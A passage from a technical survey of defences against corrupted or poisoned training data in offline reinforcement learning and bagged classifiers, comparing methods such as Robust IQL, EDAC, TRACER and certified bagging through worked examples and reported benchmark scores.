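Suppose forward makes up 90% of the recorded actions in the lobby and the locker makes up 10%. An attacker relabels some actions so that the locker's share rises to 40%, and assume for simplicity that the learned values stay at 7 and 4. With a weak penalty, β = 1, the policy's use of the locker rises from 0.6% to 3.2%. With a strong penalty, β = 0.1, it rises from 7.6% to 33%. A strong penalty protects against false rewards by reducing the influence of the learned values, but it also increases the influence of the recorded actions, so no single value of β is best against both kinds of corruption.

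In Yang and colleagues' tests, deliberately chosen false actions harmed IQL far more than random ones. Their bound seems more reassuring, because false states and actions enter ζ only through the logarithm of the factor by which they change the recorded action proportions. Multiplying an action's share by 100 adds only 4.6 for each affected record. But if the attacker inserts an action that never occurs in clean data, that factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

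### Pessimism when the rewards are wrong

A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions it has overestimated, and the largest overestimates usually come from actions with few records. A common remedy is to subtract from each estimate an amount, called a *pessimism bonus*, that shrinks as the number of records grows.

Pessimism can also protect against false rewards, if the people or machines that produced the data mostly behaved well. Suppose the learner subtracts 20/√n at each step, where n is the number of records of the chosen action. The dataset has 990 records of each action on the way to the office but only 10 of using the locker. The four steps to the office lose about 0.6 each, leaving that route a value of 4.5, while the locker loses 6.3. If an attacker raises the locker's reward from 4 to 9, its value after the penalty is only 2.7, and the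 robot goes to the office. It would go there even if someone replaced every reward in the dataset with zero, since the office route would be worth −2.5 and the locker −6.3.

However, the result depends on how well the data covers each route. If the locker had 990 records and each step to the office had 10, the robot would use the locker even with correct rewards. If the dataset covered both routes equally well, pessimism would do little to counter false rewards. An attacker who can add records can remove the protection by adding many false ones for the locker. Pessimism therefore works best against an attacker who can change rewards but not how often each action appears.

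### How much return a learner can recover

Zhang and colleagues combine pessimism with robust regression, which limits the influence of a small share of false records on the fitted model. Their algorithm, robust value iteration, starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards. At each step it fits a linear model to the sum of the recorded reward and the estimated value of the next state. It then subtracts a bonus from the model's estimate, limits the result to the range of possible returns, and selects the action with the highest value.

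The bonus has to allow for corruption as well as for a shortage of data. With a small table of states and actions, the part due to corruption is roughly

H√(ε/ν)

where H is the number of steps, ε is the corrupted share of the transitions, and ν is the share of the data that records this state and action. With ε at 1%, a pair that makes up a quarter of the data loses 0.2H. A pair that makes up only 1% loses H, which is the highest return possible when average rewards lie between 0 and 1. An attacker could have falsified every one of its records, so the algorithm gives it no credit.

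If the data cover every direction in the feature space well, the algorithm doesn't need the bonus. With unlimited data, its remaining loss is then at most of order H³dε, where d is the number of features. This differs from the earlier lower bound, Hdε, only in its dependence on H. The lower bound holds even if the learner can choose how to collect the data, and it leaves little chance of learning a good policy when d is as large as 1/ε. If an attacker controls 1% of the transitions, that is only about 100 features.

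With partial coverage, the algorithm's loss is measured against any policy that the data cover, which may not be the best policy overall. The loss that remains is at most of order H²d√(κε). In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio between how often the covered policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. With 1% corruption (ε = 0.01), √ε is ten times as large as ε. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a tighter bonus could narrow this gap.

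To calculate the bonus, the algorithm needs to know ε or a close upper limit on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can't be avoided in general. Imagine 10,000 records of a single choice between two actions. Action A has 100 records, all with a reward of 1. Action B has 9,900 records with an average reward of 0.5. There are two possible explanations:

- The data are clean, and A really is better.
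- A always earns 0, and an attacker has changed all 100 of its rewards to 1.

The dataset is the same in both cases. A learner guaranteed to approach the best policy on every clean dataset has to choose A, so it loses 0.5 if the data are poisoned. A learner that knows an attacker may have changed 1% of the records can choose B, but then it loses 0.5 if the data are clean. A learner working by trial and error could try A a few more times to check.

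Better coverage reduces the problem. If A had 1,000 records instead of 100, an attacker with the same budget could move its average reward by only 0.1. If the observed averages were 0.55 for A and 0.5 for B, A's true average could be as low as 0.45, and trusting the data would then lose 0.05 in average reward. This is why, under full coverage, the algorithm works without being given ε, provided its regression method doesn't need ε either.

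### When there are more features than records

Because these guarantees depend on d, they are useless for policies with thousands of input features. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and the learner doesn't know which. There may be more features than recorded trajectories, and the attacker can alter a fraction ε of the trajectories.

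Subtracting a bonus from every state and action works badly here. Because the relevant features are unknown, the bonus has to allow for the worst small set of features separately at each state and action. Averaged over states and actions, this bonus is much larger than the uncertainty from any one set, so the estimates become too low to be useful. Tran and colleagues show that this happens even with clean data.

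They use an actor-critic method instead. The actor supplies a policy, and the critic finds the lowest starting value for that policy that is consistent with the data. The actor then shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns higher values, and the two steps repeat. Because the policy is fixed before the critic estimates its value, the estimate needs to be pessimistic only about that policy's value at the start of the episode, not about every possible action.

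With enough data covering one good policy, the loss is at most of order H³√(κsε), where κ is now measured over small sets of features. On the same scale, the guarantee from Zhang and colleagues has d in place of s. If s = 10 of d = 10,000 features matter and the other quantities are equal, the new bound is about 32 times smaller.

This bound relies on a regression method that is too slow for large problems. A faster method replaces √ε with the fourth root of ε, which raises the factor from 0.1 to 0.32 when an attacker corrupts 1% of the trajectories. The critic must still search over small sets of features, and Tran and colleagues know of no efficient way to do so without further assumptions about the data. The result shows what a dataset could support in principle but doesn't yet provide a practical defence.

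### Penalising sharp minima

Xu and Chen leave IQL's losses as they are and change how training minimises one of them. They suspect that corrupted data lead training to *sharp minima*, where a small change in the network's weights greatly increases the loss. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) looks for weights θ whose neighbours also have a low loss:

min over θ, max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ, of L(θ + e)

In each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that most increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. To a first approximation, this adds ρ times the length of the gradient to the loss. SAM is therefore close to the gradient regularisation that *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* tested on image classifiers.

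Xu and Chen applied SAM only to the state value V. In a trial on one task, applying it to the policy or the Q-function alone lowered the score. Their main experiments used three simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper), with three random seeds per setting. They corrupted 30% of the data, altering either states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards. The table gives normalised scores averaged over the six settings for each type of corruption. Robust IQL is a version of IQL that Yang and colleagues modified to withstand corruption.

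| Method | Corruption | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Random | 34.5 | 44.4 |
| IQL | Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| Robust IQL | Random | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Robust IQL | Adversarial | 38.2 | 40.1 |

IQL improved in all twelve of its settings, but Hopper accounts for almost four fifths of the average gain under adversarial corruption. The Hopper score under the adversarial mixture rose from 16 to 55, with a standard deviation of 28 across the three seeds.

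Robust IQL did worse with SAM in four of its twelve settings, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent for both methods. Robust IQL's score fell from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper under the adversarial mixture, and from 26.9 to 19.6 on Walker2d under the random mixture. The other two falls, both on HalfCheetah under adversarial corruption, were smaller than 3 points. With so few seeds, some of these differences may be due to chance.

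The distance ρ also varied from 0.1 to 1.0, depending on the algorithm, the task and whether the corruption was random or adversarial. Someone with only a corrupted dataset would struggle to make the same choices, because they wouldn't know the type of corruption and couldn't test each policy in a clean environment. The experiments also did not corrupt next states, the field where false data hurt IQL most in Yang and colleagues' tests.

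## Ensembles of value functions trained on one corrupted dataset

A pessimistic learner lowers its estimates for actions with few records, so it needs to know how many records each action has. It can count them directly when the states and actions fit in a table, but a walking robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds that almost never repeats exactly. Many offline methods therefore train an *ensemble*, a group of Q-functions that learn from the same dataset, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that records are scarce. Disagreement is a poor indicator of whether those records are accurate. In experiments on corrupted data, two well-known ensemble methods did about as badly as behaviour cloning, or worse. Ensembles have been more useful for deciding which recorded data to trust. All the experiments below trained policies rather than classifiers.

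### Acting on a low estimate

The Q-functions in an ensemble start with different random weights. Where the data contain many similar records, training pulls them all towards the same values. Where there are few, the estimates keep part of their initial differences. If the estimates for an action have mean m and standard deviation σ, a cautious learner can rank actions by

m(s, a) − kσ(s, a)

where k sets the degree of caution. Taking the lowest estimate has a similar effect. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of two lies 0.56σ below the mean on average, and the lowest of ten lies 1.54σ below it.

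Suppose the parcel robot's dataset contains no record of turning left in the lobby. Ten Q-functions might give this action values ranging from −5 to 12. The robot would turn left if it used only the Q-function that gave 12, but not if it used the lowest of the ten values.

*EDAC* (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) uses the lowest estimate and adds a training term that makes the Q-functions differ more. *MSG* (model standard-deviation gradients) subtracts a multiple of σ, and each of its Q-functions learns from its own targets. Both train the policy to choose actions whose cautious estimates are high, whereas IQL's policy imitates recorded actions.

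### Errors that every member shares

In the earlier example, someone altered two of the ten hall records so that going forward seemed to lead to the stairwell, which lowered the average target from 9 to 5. Ten Q-functions trained on these records would all learn a value of 5, because 5 fits the records best whatever their initial weights. They would also all assign a value of 3 to going forward from the lobby and 4 to using the locker. Because their values are identical, subtracting a penalty for disagreement changes nothing, and the robot leaves every parcel in the locker, as it would with one Q-function.

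More generally, the estimate from member i of an ensemble is

Qᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) + b(s, a) + eᵢ(s, a)

where Q is the true value, b is the error that comes from the data, and eᵢ is the error that comes from that member's starting weights. Averaging K members with independent errors divides the variance of the last term by K but leaves b unchanged. The spread σ measures only the last term. If an attacker adds more false records of the same kind, b grows while σ shrinks, so the estimates agree more closely as they get worse.

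Ensembles do detect some corruption. Yang and colleagues found that Q-functions disagreed more about the corrupted parts of their datasets than about the clean parts. A likely reason is that random changes give a record an unusual combination of state and action, where few other records constrain the estimate. The altered hall records don't cause this extra disagreement, because they have the same state and action as the true ones.

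### How the methods compared

Yang and colleagues trained six existing methods and their own, Robust IQL, on the same corrupted datasets. The tasks were HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, in which a simulated body runs, walks or hops. The "medium-replay" data came from an agent that was still learning, so it mixes poor and fairly good behaviour. As before, one field was corrupted in 30% of the transitions. They ran each method with four random seeds.

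The table gives each method's normalised score, averaged over the twelve settings for each type of corruption, and the average percentage fall from its score with clean data. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the values of actions that the dataset doesn't contain, without relying on a large ensemble. SQL (sparse Q-learning), like IQL, learns only from recorded actions.

| Method | Score, random | Fall, random | Score, adversarial | Fall, adversarial |
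|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| SQL | 33.8 | 45.0% | 25.8 | 57.5% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

EDAC and MSG lost more than any other method, and neither did much better than behaviour cloning, which imitates the data. On a second collection of datasets, in which half the data came from an expert, behaviour cloning did far better than both. Under random corruption, it scored 69.3, compared with 19.4 for EDAC and 7.6 for MSG. On Walker2d, corrupting just 10% of the transitions seriously harmed both ensembles, unless the corrupted field was the action.

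EDAC's average score combines very different results for different corrupted fields. With random noise in the actions, it scored 77.1 across the three tasks, compared with 63.3 for IQL and 72.7 for Robust IQL. With random noise in states or next states, it scored about 1. EDAC probably copes well with noisy actions because its policy is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, not to copy the actions in the data. A false action therefore affects the policy only through those estimates. When the attacker chose the false actions deliberately, EDAC's score fell to 33.4.

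The pattern was the opposite for corrupted rewards. EDAC scored 15.2 when the rewards were random and 39.6 when the attacker reversed their signs, so adversarial corruption isn't always more harmful than random corruption in this benchmark. Yang and colleagues had chosen a wide range for the random rewards because offline methods coped well with smaller changes.

The adversarial attack was also limited because it chose which transitions to alter at random, although it optimised the false states, actions and next states. An attacker with full access to the dataset could instead concentrate the changes on a few important states, as in the attack that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

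### Limiting the pull of extreme targets

Robust IQL keeps IQL's weighted imitation and makes three changes. The simplest is to normalise the states, rescaling each dimension to mean 0 and variance 1 across all recorded states and next states. Earlier researchers had found this made little difference with clean data, but it improved IQL in most of the corrupted settings.

Another change replaces the squared error in the loss for the Q-function with the *Huber loss*. For an error x and a threshold δ, the loss is

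x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

The loss is quadratic below the threshold and linear above it. With δ = 1, no record can pull on the estimate with a force greater than 1, however extreme its target. In the hall, eight records have a target of 9 and two have a false target of −11. Squared error gives an estimate of 5. This loss gives 8.75, where the pull of the eight correct records balances the combined force of 2 from the false ones. Going forward from the lobby is then worth 6.75, more than the locker's 4, so the robot goes to the office.

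This works because the false records are a minority. If the attacker alters six of the ten, the Huber estimate falls to about −10.3, whereas squared error gives −3. The benchmark rarely produces a false majority. When 30% of records are falsified at random, fewer than one in twenty groups of ten have one, but an attacker who can choose the records needs to change only six in a group to create one.

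Yang and colleagues also prove that the Huber loss recovers the correct targets for a fixed V as the dataset grows, even when the targets have heavy tails. If the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + ν, the error shrinks at least as fast as

N^(−min(ν/(1+ν), 1/2))

where N is the number of transitions. With ν = 1 or more, this is the usual 1/√N. With ν = 0.5, it takes 1,000 times as much data to make the error ten times smaller. But the proof assumes that the noise averages zero for every record. An attacker who pushes all the false targets in the same direction breaks this assumption, so the guarantee covers some kinds of severe noise but not poisoning in general.

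### Why the lower of two estimates can run away

The usual implementation of IQL already trains two Q-functions and takes the lower estimate, which is called *clipped double Q-learning*. Yang and colleagues compared it with a version that trains only one. On Hopper and Walker2d, the version with one Q-function did notably worse under most kinds of corruption, but better when the next states were false.

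The minimum helps because the two estimates tend to differ more for corrupted records. Suppose they are 6.9 and 7.1 for a clean record, and 5 and 9 for a corrupted one. Both pairs average 7, but the minimums are 6.9 and 5. IQL trains the policy to imitate the records, weighting each by the exponential of its advantage. With β = 1 and the state value unchanged, using the minimum instead of the average cuts the clean record's weight by about a tenth and divides the corrupted record's weight by about seven.

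False next states produce extreme targets, which make the two estimates differ widely. The state value V learns from the lower estimate and then supplies the targets for earlier states, so their values fall too. At the next update, the learner takes the minimum again. Suppose the values are already large and negative, and taking the minimum increases their size by a fraction k. Each update then multiplies their size by roughly

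γ(1 + k)

With γ = 0.99, the values fall without limit if k stays above about 1%. Yang and colleagues saw IQL's values collapse this way on Hopper. A single Q-function avoided the collapse because it learned an average instead of repeatedly taking the lower of two estimates.

Robust IQL's remaining change is to train three or five Q-functions and use a low *quantile* of their estimates, as a compromise between the average and the minimum. The quantile is the value a fraction α of the way up the sorted list. With five estimates, α = 0 gives the lowest, α = 0.25 the second lowest and α = 0.5 the median. If the estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, these lie on average 1.16σ, 0.50σ and 0 below the mean. Robust IQL uses this quantile both to train V and to weight the records that the policy imitates. It uses disagreement between Q-functions to reduce the influence of doubtful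 records, whereas EDAC and MSG use it mainly to avoid actions missing from the data.

### What accounts for Robust IQL's score

To test the three changes, Yang and colleagues corrupted each of the four fields independently in 20% of the transitions, so about 59% of transitions had at least one corrupted field. They then removed one change at a time on Walker2d and Hopper. Each removal lowered the average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it the most.

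They also tested each type of corruption separately. Normalisation helped with all four. The Huber loss helped more with false rewards and next states, and the quantile helped more with false states and actions. When they removed the quantile, they went back to the minimum of two Q-functions, which is still an ensemble, so the experiment shows the benefit of a better-chosen ensemble estimate but doesn't test whether having an ensemble helps.

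The reported scores probably overstate what a defender could expect. Yang and colleagues chose from 24 combinations of the number of Q-functions, α and δ, separately for each task, corrupted field and type of corruption. For Hopper with false next states, they used five Q-functions and α = 0.5, which is the median and involves no pessimism. IQL's two main settings stayed the same throughout. A defender with only a corrupted dataset couldn't tune the method this way. Yang and colleagues do suggest five Q-functions, α = 0.1 and δ = 1 as general values for mixed corruption. But they describe small values of δ as close to squared error, which is the reverse of what their formula implies.

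The protection also depends on the size of the changes. When the attacker could alter actions by up to two standard deviations instead of one, Robust IQL's score fell from 66.1 to 7.9 on Walker2d and from 63.6 to 23.8 on Hopper. With false rewards or next states on Walker2d, the larger limit made little difference. The defence adds little training time. On Hopper, 1,000 training steps took 9.2 seconds with Robust IQL, 8.7 with IQL and 14.1 with EDAC.

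### Giving doubtful records less weight

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, use uncertainty to decide how much each record should count when the Q-function is fitted. Their attacker can change rewards and next states while the data are being collected. The weight of record i is

wᵢ = min(1, α/Uᵢ)

Here α is a setting the defender chooses, unrelated to the quantile above. Uᵢ compares how much two candidate Q-functions could differ on record i with how much they differ on the whole dataset. Uᵢ is large when the rest of the data provides little information about that record.

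In a table of states and actions, Uᵢ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total weight of the records with the same state and action, so the weights depend on each other. Ye and colleagues start with every weight at 1 and recalculate until none changes by more than a factor of two. With α = 0.1, each record of an action with 100 records keeps its full weight. For an action with only four records, repeating the calculation until the weights stopped changing would give each record a weight of 0.04.

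The weights limit how much a false record can affect the fit where little other data constrains it. Let ζ be the total amount by which corruption shifts the learner's targets. The margin of error the learner must allow for grows with √ζ under ordinary least squares and with αζ under weighting, where α is a parameter of the weights. A defender who knows ζ can therefore choose α to keep the margin small.

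In the resulting bound on lost return, the corruption term is proportional to ζ/n and to a measure of how well the data cover the best policy. Zhang and colleagues' bound for partial coverage grows with the square root of the corrupted share, so it shrinks more slowly as corruption falls. However, Ye and colleagues' measure of coverage depends on the weights, and they can bound it only by assuming that the data cover every direction in the feature space. Under that assumption, the corruption term in the linear case with d features is of order dζ/n, which matches their lower bound.

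The theory requires ζ to be known. When it isn't, Ye and colleagues suggest that α could be set in proportion to 1/√n, but this works only if ζ is at most of order √n. For 10,000 trajectories, that limit is about 100, ignoring constants, which is equivalent to 100 steps with the largest possible shift.

Their practical version, *UWMSG*, adds weights to MSG. It trains ten Q-functions and divides each record's squared error by the standard deviation of their estimates if this is greater than 1. A record with a standard deviation of 5 gets a fifth of the usual weight. In tests with ten seeds and random and adversarial changes to rewards and next states, UWMSG had an average return of 2,213, compared with 1,084 for MSG and 630 for EDAC. It did better than MSG in all twelve settings. However, the averages use raw returns, and HalfCheetah, where returns can be much larger, accounts for about two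 thirds of the gain over MSG.

When Yang and colleagues ran UWMSG on their benchmark, it scored 34.0 under random corruption and 20.0 under adversarial corruption, well above MSG but below IQL. They suspect that its uncertainty estimates are unstable. The parcel example suggests another limit, which is that the weight depends only on state and action. All ten hall records therefore get the same weight, and their weighted average is still 5. The Huber loss can treat the two false records differently from the other eight because it depends on how far each target is from the estimate.

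### Learning a distribution of values

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TRACER, which replaces each Q-function in the ensemble with a model of the whole distribution of possible returns. TRACER treats the recorded states, actions and rewards as evidence about this distribution. Additional networks try to reconstruct each of these fields from the other fields and the estimated return. The training loss penalises both poor reconstructions and changes in the estimated return when a reconstructed field replaces the recorded one. The method thus uses the relationships among the fields to limit the effect of a false one.

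TRACER then gives less weight to records with widely spread return distributions. It measures the spread by *entropy*, written 𝓗, and multiplies this part of the loss by

1/exp(𝓗)

For a uniform distribution over an interval, exp(𝓗) is the interval's width. Before rescaling, a record whose return is spread evenly over a range of 10 therefore gets a fifth of the weight of one with a range of 2. The rest of the method resembles Robust IQL, with a Huber loss, a low quantile over the ensemble and weighted imitation.

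To check whether entropy identifies corruption, the researchers drew batches of 32 clean and 32 corrupted records and compared the average entropy of the two groups. The corrupted group had the higher average more often as training went on, although the trend fluctuated. But a difference between group averages is much easier to detect than a single false record. The entropy also depends on a record's state, action and reward but not on its next state, so it couldn't distinguish the true hall records from the altered ones.

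On the benchmark with one false field at a time, TRACER scored 61.1 under random corruption and 58.1 under adversarial corruption, compared with 60.0 and 56.2 for Robust IQL. These gains are too small to show that TRACER is generally better. The scores for Robust IQL and most other methods are identical to those in Yang and colleagues' paper, so they appear to be taken from it rather than from new runs. The exception is UWMSG, which scored 27.5 and 17.5 in the TRACER paper, 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than in the earlier paper. Both differences are larger than TRACER's lead over Robust IQL.

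TRACER had a clearer advantage when all four fields were corrupted, each at a rate of 30%. If the corrupted records for each field are chosen independently, about 76% of transitions contain at least one error. Averaged over random and adversarial corruption, TRACER scored 24.5, about a quarter of an expert's score. Robust IQL scored 20.3, IQL 18.3, behaviour cloning 16.0 and EDAC 0.7.

### Sequence models, repaired data and new trials

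Some later methods don't rely on ensembles of value functions. A *decision transformer* treats a trajectory as a sequence and predicts each action from the preceding steps. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary decision transformer scored 46.0 under random corruption and 42.7 under adversarial corruption, ahead of IQL both times. With randomly corrupted states it scored 51.1, compared with 39.4 for Robust IQL, probably because the earlier steps help it interpret a false state. With randomly corrupted actions it scored only 20.7.

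*Robust Decision Transformer* adapts this approach to small, corrupted datasets. It randomly drops parts of the model's internal representation during training, uses a Gaussian weighting of the data, and repeatedly corrects the records (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*). ADG recovers the dataset with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. Neither defence is based on disagreement among Q-functions, and neither is the sharpness-aware minimisation that Xu and Chen added to Robust IQL.

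He and colleagues propose *RPEX*, which starts with a policy trained by Robust IQL and improves on it through new trials. They found that corruption leaves the policy with small probabilities of choosing many bad actions. This matters little in an offline test, where the policy always takes its most likely action, but it wastes trials when the policy explores. RPEX keeps the original policy fixed and trains a second one. It takes a candidate action from each and usually chooses the one with the higher estimated value. It also penalises actions that seem worse than average for the state, especially if the policy they came from rarely chooses them.

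In the main experiment, random noise affected 30% of the offline transitions, and each new trajectory had a 50% chance of corruption when it was stored. RPEX raised the average score from 58.4 to 75.2 over five seeds, while continuing to train with Robust IQL lowered it to 54.9. The starting score is also useful as a check on Robust IQL, because it is close to the 60.0 in the original paper. But the final score isn't comparable with offline results, since RPEX can try actions in the real environment and only the stored records are corrupted. The new trials didn't help when states were false, and the average score fell from 43.4 to 42.0.

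RPEX combines two policies, but its protection against the corrupted offline data comes from Robust IQL, which uses an ensemble of Q-functions. TRACER and UWMSG also use ensembles. RPEX's high score is therefore not evidence that ensembles alone can protect a policy trained offline.

### Attackers who know the defence

In the adversarial tests of Robust IQL, the attacker chose false states, actions and next states to which an EDAC agent gave low values. TRACER's tests followed the same approach, with value functions trained in advance. These attacks are harder to withstand than random noise in many settings, but they aren't designed to defeat the method under test.

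An attacker who knew the defender used a Huber loss could create a false majority at a few important states. The attacker could target methods that give less weight to uncertain records by adding many consistent false records. The Q-functions would then give similar values for these records, so the records would keep their full weight. This second attack relies on every Q-function being trained on all the false records, which the defender could avoid by training each one on a separate part of the data.

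## Bootstrap resampling and bagging

Each Q-function in the ensembles above learned from every false record in the dataset. *Bagging*, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each model on its own random sample of the data, then combines the models' predictions by voting or averaging. Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996 to make unstable models more reliable. It can also defend against poisoning if most of the samples miss the poisoned records. The proofs and experiments on this defence are about classifiers. Researchers have also used resampling to train Q-functions, but for other purposes.

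### Three meanings of "bootstrapping"

In statistics, the bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular data collected. It draws n records at random, with replacement, from a dataset of n, so some records appear several times and others not at all. Repeating the calculation on many of these *resamples* shows how much the result varies. Bagging trains each of its models on one such resample.

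In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" usually means updating one value estimate from another rather than resampling data. A method can do both. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes Q-functions that learn from resampled data and update their estimates from their own earlier ones.

*Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) uses "bootstrapping" to mean a way of training classifiers when some labels are wrong. One version replaces each label with a weighted mix of the recorded label and the label that the model considers most likely. Suppose a photo of a dog is labelled as a cat, but the model predicts that it is a dog. If the recorded label has a weight of 0.8, the training target becomes 80% cat and 20% dog, so the false label has less influence. A label that matches the model's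 prediction keeps its full influence. But if many similar photos have the same false label, the model will learn to predict that label and the mixing will no longer help.

### How many resamples are clean

Suppose r of the n records are poisoned and each model trains on k random draws. A single draw misses the poison with probability 1 − r/n. The draws are independent, so the whole resample is clean with probability

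(1 − r/n)^k

An ordinary bootstrap resample draws as many records as the dataset contains (k = n), so in a large dataset the probability that it includes none of the r poisoned records is about e^(−r). About 37% of resamples are clean if one record is poisoned, but only 0.7% are clean if five are. Collecting more clean data doesn't change these figures, because the resamples grow with the dataset.

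Smaller resamples are more likely to be clean. If 1% of the records are poisoned, more than half of the resamples are clean only if each contains at most 68 records. This limit is the same whether the dataset has ten thousand records or ten million.

A model may still make the right choice even if its resample contains a little poison. In the parcel example, two of the ten hall records falsely lead to the stairwell. If each Q-function learns from its own ten draws from these records, it favours the office when no more than one draw is false. This happens only 38% of the time, so the locker wins the vote in a large ensemble. With only three draws each, 51% of the Q-functions would draw no false record, and the office would narrowly win.

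Averaging the Q-functions wouldn't help, whatever the size of the resamples. The average value of going forward from the hall would be 5, the same as for one Q-function trained on all ten records.

Bagging is better suited to accidental errors. Some models, such as decision trees, can change a lot when a few records change, and combining many of them smooths out these differences. If the models' errors each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average of B models has an error variance of

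ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

With a correlation of 0.5 and 50 models, the variance of their average is 0.51σ², about half that of a single model. As with the Q-function ensembles, errors that all the models share remain, including those from large-scale poisoning.

Small resamples give more protection, but a model trained on 68 records may not be much use. For policies, protection also depends on whether the defender resamples transitions or whole trajectories. In the earlier example of 1,000 trajectories with 200 transitions each, suppose an attacker falsifies ten whole trajectories. If the defender resamples transitions, each model can train on only 68 of them before most resamples contain poison. If the defender resamples whole trajectories, the limit is 68 trajectories, or 13,600 transitions. But if the attacker instead put two false transitions in every trajectory, every resample of whole trajectories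 would contain poison.

### Treating poison as outliers

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, were early to propose bagging as a defence. They tested it on a widely used spam filter and on a system that detects attacks on websites. They considered the results very promising but preliminary.

They argue that poisoned records are a kind of outlier. Earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the most unusual records are less likely to be drawn. By the formula above, if each poisoned record were a tenth as likely to be drawn as a clean one, the limit with 1% poison would rise from 68 draws to 686.

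This defence works only if the poison looks unusual. A resampling scheme that looked for points far from their neighbours, for example, would probably miss the tight clusters of poison in Koh and colleagues' attacks.

### A certificate for bagged classifiers

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned the chance of a clean resample into a certificate. Imagine training a classifier on every possible resample of k records and asking each one to label the same test image. Let p₁ be the share of votes for the most popular label and p₂ the share for the runner-up. An attacker then alters r of the n training records. The chance that a resample contains at least one altered record is

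q = 1 − (1 − r/n)^k

The remaining resamples are unchanged, so their classifiers vote as before. In the worst case, all the affected classifiers switch from the most popular label to the runner-up. This lowers p₁ by q and raises p₂ by q, so the ensemble's label stays the same if

p₁ − p₂ > 2q

If the attacker can only delete records, a lead greater than q is enough. Altering a record does more harm because it amounts to deleting one record and adding another. Jia and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing to cover any mixture of additions, deletions and alterations. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger poisoning size without assumptions about how the individual classifiers learn.

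Even if all the classifiers agree, q must be below one half, so most resamples must be clean. Jia and colleagues used resamples of 500 images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training. At that size, no certificate can cover more than 69 altered images, or 0.14% of the data.

Jia and colleagues could not train a classifier on every possible resample, so they trained 1,000 and used their votes to calculate a lower limit for p₁ and an upper limit for p₂. They chose these limits so that, with at least 99.9% confidence, the certificates for all 10,000 test images are correct. The remaining 0.1% allows for an unlucky choice of resamples. Such high confidence across all the images requires cautious limits, so even if all 1,000 classifiers agree, the lower limit for p₁ is only 98.2%.

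A defender can also use the certificate on data that someone may already have poisoned, without knowing which records are false. If the certified poisoning size is 50 and the dataset differs from the clean one by at most 50 records, training on either dataset would give the same label.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the ensemble labels correctly and whose certificates cover the chosen amount of poison. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, it was 91.1% for 100 poisoned images. Each classifier trained on only 100 draws, which made q about 15%, so a label needed a lead of 31 percentage points.

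Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with two earlier certificates on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s. One used differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one record, and the other randomly changed features and labels. With 50 of the 13,007 training images poisoned, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while both earlier methods had 0%. The earlier methods train every classifier on the whole dataset, so none of their classifiers is completely free of poisoned data.

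Larger resamples made the ensemble more accurate when there was no attack, but its certified accuracy fell faster as the amount of poison grew. Pretraining on another image collection eased this trade-off on CIFAR-10 because each classifier then needed fewer new examples. The certificate covers only those new examples, so an attacker who had poisoned the pretrained network could bypass it.

### Certifying many predictions at once

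Certifying each test image separately allows for a different attack on each one, but a real attacker must use the same poisoned dataset against every prediction. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates how many predictions a single attack could change.

They illustrate the difference with three classifiers and three images. Each classifier is wrong about a different image, so every image has two correct votes and one wrong one. An attacker who controls one classifier can change the result for either image that classifier had labelled correctly, so none of the three predictions is safe when considered separately. But the image that the classifier had already labelled wrongly keeps its two correct votes, so at least one prediction survives any attack on a single classifier.

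For a real test set, Chen and colleagues treat the search for the most harmful attack as an optimisation problem. They assume the attacker fully controls any classifier whose training sample contains a poisoned record. Solving the problem exactly can take too long, so they split the test set into groups and find the worst attack on each. Adding up the damage gives a valid but more cautious guarantee, because it again allows a different attack for each group.

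They also found that ordinary bagging is vulnerable because some records appear in many training samples by chance. With 50 classifiers that each train on a fiftieth of the data, a typical record appears in about one sample, but a few records out of 60,000 appear in seven. An attacker who knows the samples can reach more than half of the classifiers by poisoning about four of those records.

*Hash bagging* is an alternative that assigns records to samples by a fixed calculation on each record's contents. Each record goes to exactly one classifier, so five added records can affect at most five classifiers. This makes it a partition ensemble, which also allows certificates that hold with certainty.

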